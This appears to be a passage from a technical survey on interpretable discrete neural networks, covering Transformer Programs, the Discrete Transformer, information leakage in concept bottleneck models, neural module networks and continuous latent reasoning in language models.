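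In an ordinary transformer, all the attention heads and feedforward layers add their results to one shared vector per token, so their contributions overlap. Friedman and colleagues designed a restricted transformer, the Transformer Program, that keeps these contributions separate. Its operations come from RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to parts of a transformer. Earlier work had used RASP in the other direction, to compile human-written programs into network weights. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues also compile programs into weights, using their own language, in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024).

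A Transformer Program has four kinds of parts:

- Named variables. Each token starts with two variables, its identity and its position. Every module takes its inputs from a fixed choice of variables and stores its result in a new one.
- Categorical attention heads. A table lists, for each value of one variable (the query), the single value of another variable (the key) that matches it. The head copies a value from the nearest matching position, or from the first position if nothing matches.
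- Numerical attention heads. These add up values from all matching positions, which lets the network count.
- Lookup tables. A feedforward layer takes two variables and outputs one category. If each variable has k possible values, the table has k² entries.

A final classifier adds up a score for each possible answer, using weights that are ordinary real numbers.

During training, Gumbel-softmax selects which variables each module takes as input and which key value matches each query value. Once training ends, these choices are the same for every input, like the gates in a logic gate network. Gumbel-softmax also selects the position from which a head copies, but that choice depends on the input. The temperature falls from 3.0 to 0.01 over 250 epochs. After training, the network always uses the most probable option, and a fixed procedure writes each module as a Python function made of if-statements.

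A small example shows how readable these programs can be. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter that appeared earlier, as in a1b2b2a. The network has to output the number that followed that letter, here 1. The learned program uses two attention heads. At every position, the first head stores the preceding token, so the position of the 1 stores an "a". At the final "a", the second head finds a position that stores an "a" and copies the token there, which is the 1. The program made no errors on the test set.

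The code is faithful in a strong sense because it is identical to the discretized network. Every path from input to output appears in it, and changing a variable in a debugger shows what the network would do after the same change. The program may still be incorrect or too hard for a person to understand.

Friedman and colleagues trained Transformer Programs on seven algorithmic tasks, using sequences of up to 16 tokens for the two bracket tasks and up to 8 for the others. They measured accuracy as the percentage of output tokens that were correct. Pruning compresses statements and removes branches that can never run.

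| Task | Required output | Accuracy | Lines of code | Lines after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | The sequence backwards | 99.79 | 1,893 | 713 |
| Histogram | How often each token occurs | 100.0 | 324 | 160 |
| Double histogram | How many distinct tokens occur equally often | 98.40 | 1,309 | 423 |
| Sorting | The tokens in order | 99.83 | 1,503 | 635 |
| Frequency ranking | The distinct tokens, most frequent first | 75.69 | 1,880 | 666 |
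| Dyck-1 | Whether the brackets so far are balanced, incomplete or invalid | 99.30 | 9,975 | 892 |
| Dyck-2 | The same with two types of bracket | 99.09 | 5,406 | 733 |

Friedman and colleagues examined a sorting program of about 300 lines and found that it reached over 99% accuracy using a collection of rules of thumb rather than the textbook method. One head looks for a 1 when filling the early positions and for a 4 when filling the later ones. If it finds a 1, the classifier raises the score for outputting 1 near the start. This is a sensible guess about where a 1 will end up in a short list, but it doesn't compare any numbers.

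Better programs exist within the same architecture, but training often fails to find them. In the hardest setting, with 16 possible tokens and sequences of up to 16, Transformer Programs fell more than 50 percentage points behind standard transformers in accuracy. A short program can reverse sequences of this size by finding the sequence's length, subtracting the current position, and copying the token at the resulting position. Three networks trained from random initialization reached only 23% to 24% accuracy on this task. When Friedman and colleagues set the attention heads and the lookup table's inputs by hand and trained the rest, three runs reached 99.9%, 99.9% and 80.8%. When they also initialized the second head's matching table randomly, accuracy fell to between 18% and 40%.

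The method also works on ordinary text, though the categories it learns have no names. In a task that labels people, places and organizations in news sentences, a Transformer Program scored 76.1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, against 70.5 for a standard transformer. The program learned to sort words into categories. One category includes "Australia", "France", "Spain" and "England". Another includes "at" and "In" but also "Saturday" and "match". A reader can see in the code exactly how the network uses the second category, but still has to work out what, if anything, it means.

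In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) tried to ease the limits on what these networks can express and learn. Their version moves gradually from Gumbel-softmax to sparsemax during training, a method the Discrete Transformer later adopted. It also changes the embeddings and both kinds of attention, making the categorical heads "uncertainty aware" and the numerical heads "position aware". In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) independently tested their own implementation of these changes on frequency ranking. Mean token accuracy was 64.98%, compared with 81.78% for the original method, and all five runs did worse than all five runs of the original. This was one reimplementation on one task, so it is weak evidence of how the changes perform elsewhere.

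### Programs that pass their tests and are still wrong

Lee and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether accurate Transformer Programs are correct. They trained 2,160 models across nine tasks, 48 network sizes and five random seeds. Seven of the tasks are those above in slightly different sizes. The other two both involve adding one- or two-digit numbers, one with letters that mark each digit's position and one without. Besides token accuracy, they measured sequence accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if every part of it is right.

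Lee and colleagues also used an existing framework to search for inputs on which a program fails. The framework translates the trained model and the task definition into logical constraints, and the Z3 solver then looks for an input on which the model violates the definition. They accepted a counterexample only after the Python program gave a wrong answer on it. A proof that no counterexample exists still depends on the constraints describing the program correctly. The alternative is to run the program on every allowed input.

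The table gives the best baseline model for each task, followed by the best result after changes to the training, in percent. The last column describes the final models.

| Task | Token accuracy | Sequence accuracy | Final sequence accuracy | Result of the search for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | None in 335,922 inputs |
| Sorting | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | None in 19,530 inputs |
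| Reversal | 99.96 | 99.79 | 99.79 | Errors found |
| Dyck-1 | 99.89 | 98.60 | 98.60 | Errors found |
| Dyck-2 | 99.35 | 95.75 | 96.50 | Errors found |
| Double histogram | 98.41 | 97.45 | 100.00 | None with up to 7 values |
| Addition with letters | 91.52 | 39.66 | 84.22 | Errors found |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89 | 16.45 | 57.60 | Errors found |
| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 | 76.30 | Errors found |

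The gap between the first two columns is largest for tasks with long or interdependent answers. A frequency-ranking program got 83% of its tokens right but answered only one question in six completely correctly. Its final score of 57.60% is not directly comparable with the baseline because it comes from the soft network, on a test set with more ties than before.

The baseline programs for histogram and sorting both had 100% sequence accuracy on their test sets, but the search still found errors in both. Given six copies of 3, the sorting program returned 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. The input contained no 1, so the program could not have been sorting by simply rearranging it. The final addition program returned 31 for 19 + 22, and the reversal program turned 3, 1, 3 into 3, 3, 3.

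Given seven copies of 4, the histogram program returned 6, although the right answer is 7 at every position. Lee and colleagues could see in the code that an attention head had correctly counted seven. The error arose later, in the classifier, which had no label for 7 because no training example required one.

They then ran a second histogram model of the same size on all 335,922 allowed inputs. It failed on 42, each containing a value that occurred six or seven times. A uniform random sample of 2,000 inputs would miss all 42 about three times out of four, so such a model can easily get a perfect score on a test set. The missing label does not explain every failure, because the model also failed on 36 of the 216 inputs with a count of six, even though 6 was available as an answer.

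After Lee and colleagues added training examples with large counts, five newly trained models were correct on every allowed input. But a trace of one of them shows that it doesn't simply output the count, as a reader would expect on seeing a variable that holds it. When the input contains seven copies of 4, the correct answer is 7, but the count variable alone adds 8.8 to the score for 6 and subtracts 7.0 from the score for 7. A later head sums the counts at all seven positions to get 49, and this sum adds 193 to the score for 7 and only 103 to the score for 6. With all other contributions included, the final scores are 67.8 for 7 and 54.4 for 6.

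A correct count can also produce a wrong answer. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct frequency ranking is 4, 3, 1. The baseline program returned 4, 4, 1. At the second output position, one head had correctly counted four 4s, and the scores were as follows:

| Contribution | Answer 3 (correct) | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except this count | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
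| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count's direct contribution, the program would have narrowly preferred 3. A new program, trained on more data with more ties, returned 4, 1, 1 for the same input. Its corresponding head correctly counted two 3s, but this count lowered the score for 3 by 8.1 and raised the score for 1 by 2.1. In both programs, someone who looked only at the variables would see accurate counts and reasonably assume that the program ranks tokens by them. The code and classifier weights show that these counts shift the scores in the wrong direction.

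Finding a counterexample did not always lead to a repair. The baseline sorting models failed on an average of 11 of the 19,530 allowed inputs. When Lee and colleagues added examples with many repeated values, the models sorted six identical numbers correctly but failed on an average of 48 inputs. After about 30 exploratory runs with various mixtures of examples, one model sorted every input correctly, but Lee and colleagues don't regard this as a reliable method.

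The time a proof takes limits how far these results extend. For double histogram, Z3 took about 100 minutes to rule out errors on inputs with six values. With seven values it hadn't finished after eight hours, so Lee and colleagues ran the program on all 279,936 such inputs and found no errors. A check at one length doesn't carry over to the next, because these programs have fixed tables for positions and counts. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could cover graphs of every size because their network repeats the same few local cases.

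### What the translation preserves

An exact translation describes only the hard network, so the discretization gap still matters. In one addition run, the soft network reached 90.50% sequence accuracy after 71 epochs. The program that Lee and colleagues extracted from the same weights got every answer digit right in only 14.16% of cases. The two scores count slightly different output positions, but that can hardly explain a 76-point difference. The loss is far larger than in the logic-gate image classifiers, perhaps because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong.

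Further training didn't recover the lost accuracy, and the addition run ended its 500 epochs with a sequence accuracy of 56.12%. On double histogram, all five soft networks exceeded 99.89% at some point, but their final programs reached 32.0%, 77.3%, 92.1%, 96.9% and 100%. A network with a low final score may therefore have learned a good soft solution that had no equally good discrete counterpart nearby.

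### Discrete wiring with continuous values

The Discrete Transformer of Zhang and colleagues produces shorter code, but the translation is no longer exact. Its variables are ordinary numbers instead of categories. An attention head copies one number from one position, a small feedforward network combines two numbers into one, and a linear output layer adds up the results with learned weights. After training, the wiring is discrete, so a reader can follow which number goes where. But because the numbers don't come from a finite set, no table can list everything a feedforward network does with them.

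Zhang and colleagues recover the code in three stages:

1. They run each attention head on validation data and test two hypotheses: that it copies from a fixed distance back, or that it copies the largest or smallest value in a recent window.
2. They record the inputs and outputs of each feedforward network and use symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits the data.
3. They start from the output layer, drop variables with very small weights, and substitute backwards until only the inputs are left.

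The first two stages produce fitted translations. Some heads matched neither hypothesis, but in the cases described, nothing later in the network used their results.

Zhang and colleagues compare the Discrete Transformer with MIPS, a 2024 method that continues the older practice of extracting state machines. MIPS approximates the hidden states of a trained recurrent network by integers and searches for formulas that describe how they change. On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the Discrete Transformer's code was perfect on 20 and MIPS's on 21. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous values, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS cannot represent. Most of the tasks come from the MIPS benchmark, but Zhang and colleagues left out benchmark tasks, such as recognizing palindromes, whose rules the Discrete Transformer's formulas can't express. For running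 totals and similar tasks, the Discrete Transformer also receives the earlier results, so the code only has to describe one update.

Of the four imperfect programs, those for binary addition and balanced parentheses reached accuracies of 0.99 and 0.98, the one for division by 3 reached 0.67, and the one simulating magnetic motion reached only 0.02. The translation probably didn't cause the two low scores, because the networks themselves apparently failed to learn these tasks. On division, the network had a mean squared error of 0.220 in training, and the square root of this is 0.469, the same as the error reported for the extracted code. On the magnetic task, both figures are 10.6. However, equal error sizes don't show that the code makes the same mistakes as the network, as a faithful translation would.

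The parity task shows what the extracted code looks like. Given a sequence of bits, the network has to output 1 if exactly one of the current and previous bits is 1. If x is the current bit and y the previous one, the extracted code computes

- v = 3.57(x − 0.41)(y − 0.41) − 0.61
- output = −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17y

The second line combines two terms, because two attention heads both copy the previous bit. Zhang and colleagues simplify the code to x + y − 2xy, which is an exact formula for parity. With the printed coefficients, which they rounded to two decimal places, the four possible inputs give:

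| x | y | Extracted code | x + y − 2xy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.014 | 0 |

Multiplying out the code gives about 0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.006, so the simplification is fair. Rounding the outputs to whole numbers gives the right answer for all four possible inputs, which proves that the rounded code is correct for bits.

It doesn't prove that the network computes x + y − 2xy. Other formulas, such as (x − y)², have the same values on the four inputs. The code for the AND of two bits makes the difference between fitting and identity plain. Its main term is

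0.19 × [3.28(x − 0.49)/(y − 0.52) − 3.06]

The complete code is within 0.004 of the right answer for all four pairs of bits. But as y approaches 0.52, the fraction usually grows without limit, whereas a small feedforward network always has a finite output, so the formula can't be what the network computes between 0 and 1. This is harmless if someone only wants a program for AND, but it matters if they want to know how the network works, or what it would do if an experimenter changed a value to something other than 0 or 1.

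Reading the code can still show which method a network uses when accuracy can't. In a task that simulates a spring, the network usually learns the rule yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ, where x is the input and y the output. When Zhang and colleagues hid the two most recent outputs, it learned yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁ instead. Substituting the first rule into itself gives the second, so both produce the same answers. A network that computes the larger of two numbers usually uses arithmetic, but without feedforward networks it learned an attention head that selects the larger number directly.

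### When exact code is too long to understand

The two frequency-ranking programs that Lee and colleagues examined have 2,145 and 2,022 lines. Each combines 96 attention heads and lookup tables, not counting the separate file of classifier weights. Any single function is easy to read, and a reader can trace any single answer by hand, but an early result can affect the final scores both directly and through several later functions. Lee and colleagues used such traces to explain particular mistakes, but say they did not recover the full ranking algorithm. Friedman and colleagues suggest reading larger programs as collections of understandable features rather than as a single algorithm.

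The programs are long partly because the learned solutions are needlessly complicated. Human-written RASP programs for sorting and reversal need two layers with one attention head each, while the best learned ones used three layers with eight heads each. In the Discrete Transformer, code for adding the last two numbers of a sequence ranges from 22 lines in small networks to 123 lines in a large one, mainly because several parts of the network learn the same job. When Zhang and colleagues penalized large output weights during training, the code from one oversized network shrank from 78 lines to 22, with little loss of accuracy.

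Some exact programs are hard to learn from even though they are well organized. To show that the architecture can solve frequency ranking, Lee and colleagues wrote a correct two-layer program by hand. It counts each value, finds where each first occurs, and looks up the answer in a table that grows roughly as Nⱽ for sequences of length N with V possible values. With N = 8 and V = 6, the table has about 262,000 entries. A reader could check any entry, but the table doesn't express the rule that more frequent values come first. Lee and colleagues don't claim that their solution is the smallest possible.

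Removing code that can't run shortens a program without changing its output, as in the pruning that reduced the Dyck-1 program from 9,975 lines to 892. Dropping variables with small weights may change the output, so Zhang and colleagues call their pruning a heuristic and compare errors before and after it on three tasks.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) combine exact and shortened translation, starting from trained transformers that were not built for the purpose. They first rewrite the whole network faithfully as a RASP program, then use causal interventions to find a small part of the program that is sufficient for the task. This often produced simple, readable programs for small transformers that had learned to handle longer inputs than those in training. But a part that is sufficient on the tested inputs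 could still leave out code that matters on rare ones. The histogram model, for example, made errors on only 42 of 335,922 inputs.

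## How a readable step can misdescribe the computation

The frequency-ranking programs used correct counts to push their scores in the wrong direction, but a reader could discover this by following the code and the classifier weights. In most discrete networks, a reader has only the values of the steps and the names the designers gave them, and those names can be misleading even when the network answers correctly. A value can carry more information than its name suggests, later steps can get their information from somewhere else, and a part of the network can do a different job from the one it is named after.

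### Soft values carry more than their labels

A soft step with the output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) reads as category one. Even if we round the step's numbers to two decimal places, there are 5,151 possible outputs, and the first category is the largest in 1,700 of them. All 1,700 read as category one, but a later layer can respond differently to each. Telling them apart takes about 10.7 bits, while a hard choice among three categories passes on at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits.

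Much of the research on this problem concerns concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of named concepts, such as "has fur", and then predict the answer from those concepts. Many of these models pass on a probability for each concept instead of a yes or no. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives an example with cats and dogs. Both animals have fur and a tail, so these concepts alone can't distinguish them. But a network trained to name the animal could make fur slightly more probable than a tail in pictures of cats, and slightly less probable in pictures of dogs. The later layers can then tell the animals apart by comparing the two numbers, while a reader sees "fur, tail" in both cases. Researchers call this leakage, and it also interferes with corrections. A person who sets "fur" to exactly 1 erases whatever the original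 number encoded, which can make the answer worse.

Leakage can occur even if training gives the network no reason to encode the answer. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to output the probabilities of two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. The correct value of both concepts was therefore "no" for every image. They then froze this network and trained a second one to predict from the two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. Half the digits were odd, so the true concept values would allow only 50% accuracy, but the second network reached 69%.

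This works because the probability of "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, and that distance varies with the digit's shape. The direction in which the images vary most predicts parity with 86% accuracy on its own, and its correlation with the "is a 4" output is −0.72.

Training the concepts and the answer together rewards the network for leaking extra information through the concept values. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments, the network must determine whether at least two of three independent numbers x, y and z are positive, but its only concepts are "x is positive" and "y is positive". The answer depends on z whenever these two disagree, so the true concepts allow at most 75% accuracy. The network exceeded 90% as long as training gave the concepts little weight relative to the answer. Each concept's value also predicted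 the sign of z with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding an unlabelled value didn't solve the problem, because it didn't consistently represent the missing concept.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information about the answer y that the soft values ĉ add to the hard values c:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

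H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the problem with x, y and z, the hard concepts leave no uncertainty when they agree and one bit when they disagree, for an average of 0.5 bits. If the soft values fully reveal the sign of z, no uncertainty remains, so the leakage is 0.5 bits.

Leakage is hard to notice because it improves the answers and can leave the concepts accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes a basketball team's name in the concept "young", which helps it predict that a person is male.

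### What hard concepts remove, and what they cost

Rounding each concept to yes or no removes the gradations. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts are uninformative about the answer. Accuracy was high with soft concepts but fell to about 50% with hard (yes-or-no) ones, as expected when the concepts are uninformative, so the gradations had been leaking information about the answer.

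On tasks where the concepts do matter, hard concepts also tend to reduce accuracy. In the strictest version, the part of the network that predicts the answer trains only on true concept values, separately from the part that predicts the concepts. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) attributes the loss of accuracy to the fact that the two parts can't adapt to each other during training. Havasi and colleagues name two other causes, with a remedy for each:

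- The list of concepts may be incomplete. They add a few unnamed yes-or-no values, which they train with REINFORCE.
- A model that predicts each concept separately may report both fur and scales, although no animal in the data has both. They predict the concepts one after another instead, so that each prediction can take the earlier ones into account.

The unnamed values are a side channel, but the user can decide whether to rely on them. If the explanation has to be complete, the model can estimate the unnamed values from the named concepts alone. Havasi and colleagues define a completeness score, which is the information the named concepts hold about the answer divided by the information the concepts and the input together hold about it. The score is 0.5 for the problem with x, y and z, because the two concepts provide half a bit of the one bit available.

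Havasi and colleagues report that the unnamed values improve accuracy without harming the concept predictions or the effect of corrections, but *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes side channels as sacrificing both interpretability and the ability to intervene. The two views are compatible on interpretability, because the named concepts can stay accurate and free of leakage and still be an incomplete account of any answer that also depended on the unnamed values.

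Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is benign. Real datasets rarely label every relevant concept, and a model without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognize a reptile unless information about scales gets through some other way. According to the paper, a leaky model can still respond properly to corrections if training also minimizes its error when all its concepts are set to their true values.

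This is a good argument for tolerating leakage in a model that people use for its accuracy and want to correct, but it doesn't make the concepts a full account of how the model reached its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. In a hard model with no side channel, though, the concepts completely determine the answer, even if there are too few of them to get it right.

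### Room for unintended content in many hard steps

A set of n variables with k values each can hold up to n log₂ k bits. One ListOps digit holds 3.3 bits. Ten nodes hold 33 bits, or 133 over four rounds if each node gets a new digit every round. The final answer is one digit, so it needs only 3.3 bits. Discretization therefore limits a single variable tightly but a whole chain of steps only loosely.

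Mahinpei and colleagues showed how much information a set of meaningless hard values can carry. They used images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and each of their concepts was whether a randomly weighted sum of an image's pixels fell below a random threshold. They trained networks to predict from these concepts whether the digit was even, which a guess would get right half the time. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs, in percent.

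| Number of random concepts | Hard values | Soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 2 | 65.3 | 71.6 |
| 5 | 72.2 | 80.6 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 50 | 78.2 | 89.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

The hard values in this experiment are all correct, since they follow from the concepts' definitions. They are useful because together they narrow down what the image can look like. The random weights are all positive, so each concept is roughly a test of how much ink the digit contains, and zeros and sixes usually contain more ink than ones and sevens. This probably also explains why the hard values stop helping after about fifty concepts, because more tests of the same quantity add little.

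Whether this counts as leakage depends on the definition. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* says that hard concepts can leak through irrelevant concepts, but the formula above would give zero, because no information beyond the hard values is passed on. Either way, if the hundred concepts had names, a reader could wrongly take the 78% accuracy as evidence that the named properties are related to parity.

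A hard variable can also hold something quite different from what its name says. Suppose that a designer adds a third yes-or-no variable to the problem with x, y and z and names it "the measurements are noisy". Training supervises the first two variables and the answer, but not the third. Noise is irrelevant to the answer, so if the third variable recorded noise, accuracy could not exceed 75%. If it records whether z is positive, accuracy can reach 100%, so training favours that. For x = 5, y = −2 and z = 3, a reader would then see:

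| Variable | Value |
|---|---|
| x is positive | Yes |
| y is positive | No |
| The measurements are noisy | Yes |
| Answer: at least two are positive | Yes |

Changing the third value to "no" changes the answer to "no", so an intervention would confirm that the answer depends on this variable. The reader might then conclude that the network treats noise as a reason to answer "yes". Every step is hard, and there is no side channel. Reordering the names helped with the relabelled digits, but it would not help here because no name on the list refers to z.

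Comparing the variable with the actual noise would expose the problem. If half the measurements are noisy, the two would agree only half the time. But even a variable that usually agrees with its name has some room for other content in the pattern of its errors. If a yes-or-no variable is right 95% of the time, that room is at most

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits

Twenty such variables could hold up to 5.7 bits of unrelated information, enough to identify one of about 50 classes. A trained network may not use this capacity, and one whose errors are random doesn't. But when there are many variables, high intermediate accuracy can't rule out hidden information.

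Training the third variable on real noise labels would make its name accurate, but the network would drop back to 75% unless someone thought to add z to the list. Using fewer variables and fewer values, as Rodionov and Prokhorenkova recommend for their graph networks, also reduces spare capacity but limits what the network can compute.

### Side channels at test time

Friede and Niepert's networks have residual connections that bypass the discrete steps, but these are turned off at test time, so a reader of the finished network can ignore them.

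Some concept models keep a permanent connection from the input to the answer, to compensate for missing concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) includes an extreme case, a model called ECBM that predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. The paper computed a published leakage score, which measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true concepts do. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052. A model that represents each concept by a vector scored 0.098, which fits the observation in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that such vectors tend to amplify leakage. ECBM scored only 0.002, because the score examines only the concepts and can't detect a path that avoids them. The figures come from a single training run per model, but the reason for ECBM's low score doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

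**The separate flow of real numbers.** This channel stays open at test time in Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's networks. The numbers affect only which neighbour a node selects, and the discrete states control how they change. The number sᵢ at node i follows the rule

new sᵢ = inc(xᵢ) + keep(xᵢ) × sᵢ + Σⱼ push(eⱼᵢ) × sⱼᵢ

where inc, keep and push are each 0 or 1, xᵢ is the node's state, and eⱼᵢ and sⱼᵢ are the state and number of an edge. This leaves some room for hidden content. If a node stayed in a state for which inc and keep are both 1, its number would count the steps, although its state never changed. A comparison between numbers could later make the count affect a selection, and someone who read only the states would not know why.

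The channel is still narrow enough to inspect. The numbers are readable and the list of states is finite, so a person can check which action each state triggers. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova include these actions in their check of the transitions. Having so few operations on numbers limits the network's expressive power.

In a transformer, each position can use attention to draw on hidden vectors that the network computed at earlier positions. Suppose a language model writes "4" as an intermediate result. The next position receives the embedding of the 4, but it also attends to vectors from the positions of the original question, which may already contain everything needed for the final answer. Selecting a single token for the intermediate result doesn't change those vectors, and ordinary language models can still attend to them at test time.

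Between iterations, Altabaa and colleagues' discrete network rebuilds each token's vector from its four labels, so only the information in those labels reaches the next iteration. The designers therefore have to know in advance what the labels must include.

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin et al., 2020) studies a similar channel in neural module networks, which translate a question into a short program and run a separate learned module for each operation. For the phrase "red car", the program is filter[red](find[car]). The find module should select all cars, and the filter module should keep the red ones. But the find module receives a transformer's vector for "car", which may also contain information about the neighbouring word "red". The find module can then select only the red cars, which leaves the filter module nothing to remove.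 In one example, a module that should have found llamas selected none, presumably because its vector also contained information about the word "eating" and no llama in the picture was eating.

They closed this channel by blanking out every word that did not belong to a module before computing that module's input. This change alone lowered answer accuracy from 69.6% to 67.3%.

### Modules that do each other's work

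A module's name describes the job its designer intended, but training on final answers rewards only the combined result. In the visual task that Subramanian and colleagues used, the network has to decide whether a sentence about two photographs is true. "All the dogs are black" becomes a program that counts the dogs, counts the black dogs, and compares the counts. The find and filter modules give each candidate box in the image a probability of containing the right object. In one example, the network answered correctly although its find module had missed a dog, because that module was also doing part of the filter's job.

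To measure how often modules did what their names suggest, people marked the correct boxes for every operation in 536 examples. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of a module's selected boxes that match the marked ones) and recall (the share of marked boxes that it selected). Perfect modules would score only 0.89, because the candidate boxes don't always fit the objects. The evaluation used the correct program for each sentence, so mistakes in translating the sentence didn't affect the score.

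Subramanian and colleagues call this measure module-wise faithfulness. In the terms used for ListOps, it measures whether intermediate values are correct, not whether later modules use them. The most informative comparison is therefore between versions whose counting modules have access to different information.

| Version | Accuracy of answers (%) | Module F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without modules | 71.7 | – |
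| Flexible counting module | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Counting by adding probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Small counting module without image features | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| The small module, with other words blanked out | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| The small module, with supervised find and filter | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| The small module, with both changes | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The flexible counting module receives the visual features of the boxes as well as the probabilities the find module assigns to them, so it can detect the objects itself. In one case it counted three objects correctly even though the find module had given meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes. A reader could not have told from the find module's output how the counting module reached its answer.

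A module that only adds up probabilities can't compensate for the find module's mistakes, since any mistake changes the count. But it counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one whole object, and it counts an object twice if two boxes overlap. A small counting module learns to ignore overlapping and improbable boxes. It has fewer than 300 parameters and no access to the image features, so it can do little of the other modules' work.

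Subramanian and colleagues improved the modules further by first training find and filter on questions from another dataset, which came with the correct boxes. Together with the blanking of other words, this supervision raised the F1 score to 0.47, well above 0.11 but only about half of the possible 0.89. Accuracy was 2.5 points lower than with the flexible version. The find module worked much better for common objects, with an average score of 0.71 for dogs and 0.05 for safety pins.

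In the text task, the network answers questions about a passage, and each module outputs probabilities over the passage's words. A cross-entropy score compares these probabilities with the words people marked as correct for 215 questions, and lower is better. Supervising only the modules that locate numbers and dates improved the overall score from 11.2 to 6.5, while answer F1 rose slightly from 65.3 to 65.7. The unsupervised find module also improved, from 13.7 to 7.6, presumably because it no longer did the supervised modules' work.

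The choice of modules also mattered. To find the longest touchdown in a football report, the program should find all the touchdowns and then select the longest. Without modules for sorting and comparing, the find module has to select the longest one itself. Removing these modules worsened the overall score from 6.5 to 8.4 and lowered answer quality from 65.7 to 63.8. Including a module that is too powerful is also a mistake, because the network can use it to bypass the named operations. When Subramanian and colleagues trained the network without example programs, adding a module that could answer directly from the passage raised answer quality from 60.8 to 63.5 but worsened the modules' score from 6.9 to 9.5.

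The evidence is mixed on whether networks handle new combinations of jobs better when each module does its intended job. In the text task, Subramanian and colleagues trained networks on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested them on minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules raised the F1 score of the answers from 32.3 to 78.3. In the visual task, they tested networks on longer programs and new combinations of modules, and the version with the least accurate modules tended to generalize best.

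## Discrete and sampled latent steps in language models

A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, a practice called chain-of-thought, already works in discrete steps. Each token (a word or part of a word) goes through the same operations as a digit in a ListOps network. The model computes logits over its vocabulary from its last hidden vector, turns them into probabilities with a softmax, and samples one token. The next step receives that token's embedding.

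Sampling reduces a distribution to a single token. In an example from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023), Asumi has 30 history books and 25 literature books, and the model has to find the total. A correct solution can begin with "30 + 25" or "25 + 30". If the model gives each opening a probability of one half and samples 30, the next step receives the embedding of 30, which doesn't show that 25 was just as likely.

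Chains of this kind are fairly easy to train because written solutions provide supervision for each step and allow teacher forcing. The chains are also readable, but later steps can still use information that isn't in the text, through attention to earlier hidden vectors.

In latent reasoning, a model reasons without writing out its steps in words. One motive is speed, since most tokens in a chain of thought serve only to make the text fluent. Another is to avoid making the model continue from a bad step it sampled early on.

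### Continuous thoughts

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, remove the discretization altogether. Their method is called Coconut, short for chain of continuous thought. If h is the last hidden vector and W the output layer, the two kinds of reasoning differ in what they pass on:

- Chain-of-thought: next input = embedding of a token sampled from softmax(Wh)
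- Coconut: next input = h

The vector h is the continuous thought. A marker after the question switches the model from text to continuous thoughts, and a second marker switches it back after a fixed number of them.

Training starts from ordinary written solutions. In stage k, continuous thoughts replace the first k written steps, and the loss covers only the remaining text. Gradients flow through the thoughts without a special estimator because the model doesn't make a discrete choice at each thought. But it has to compute the thoughts one after another even during training, which makes training hard to parallelize. Hao and colleagues also point out that the loss rewards thoughts for helping to predict later text, not for representing the steps they replaced.

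Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2 on logic puzzles that require finding a path of up to six steps through a network of related concepts. The model trained on written chains of reasoning often invented links or ended at the wrong concept. Coconut, which reasons with continuous thoughts instead, became more accurate as it used more of them. According to Hao and colleagues, a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once, so the model can explore them in parallel and drop the bad ones later.

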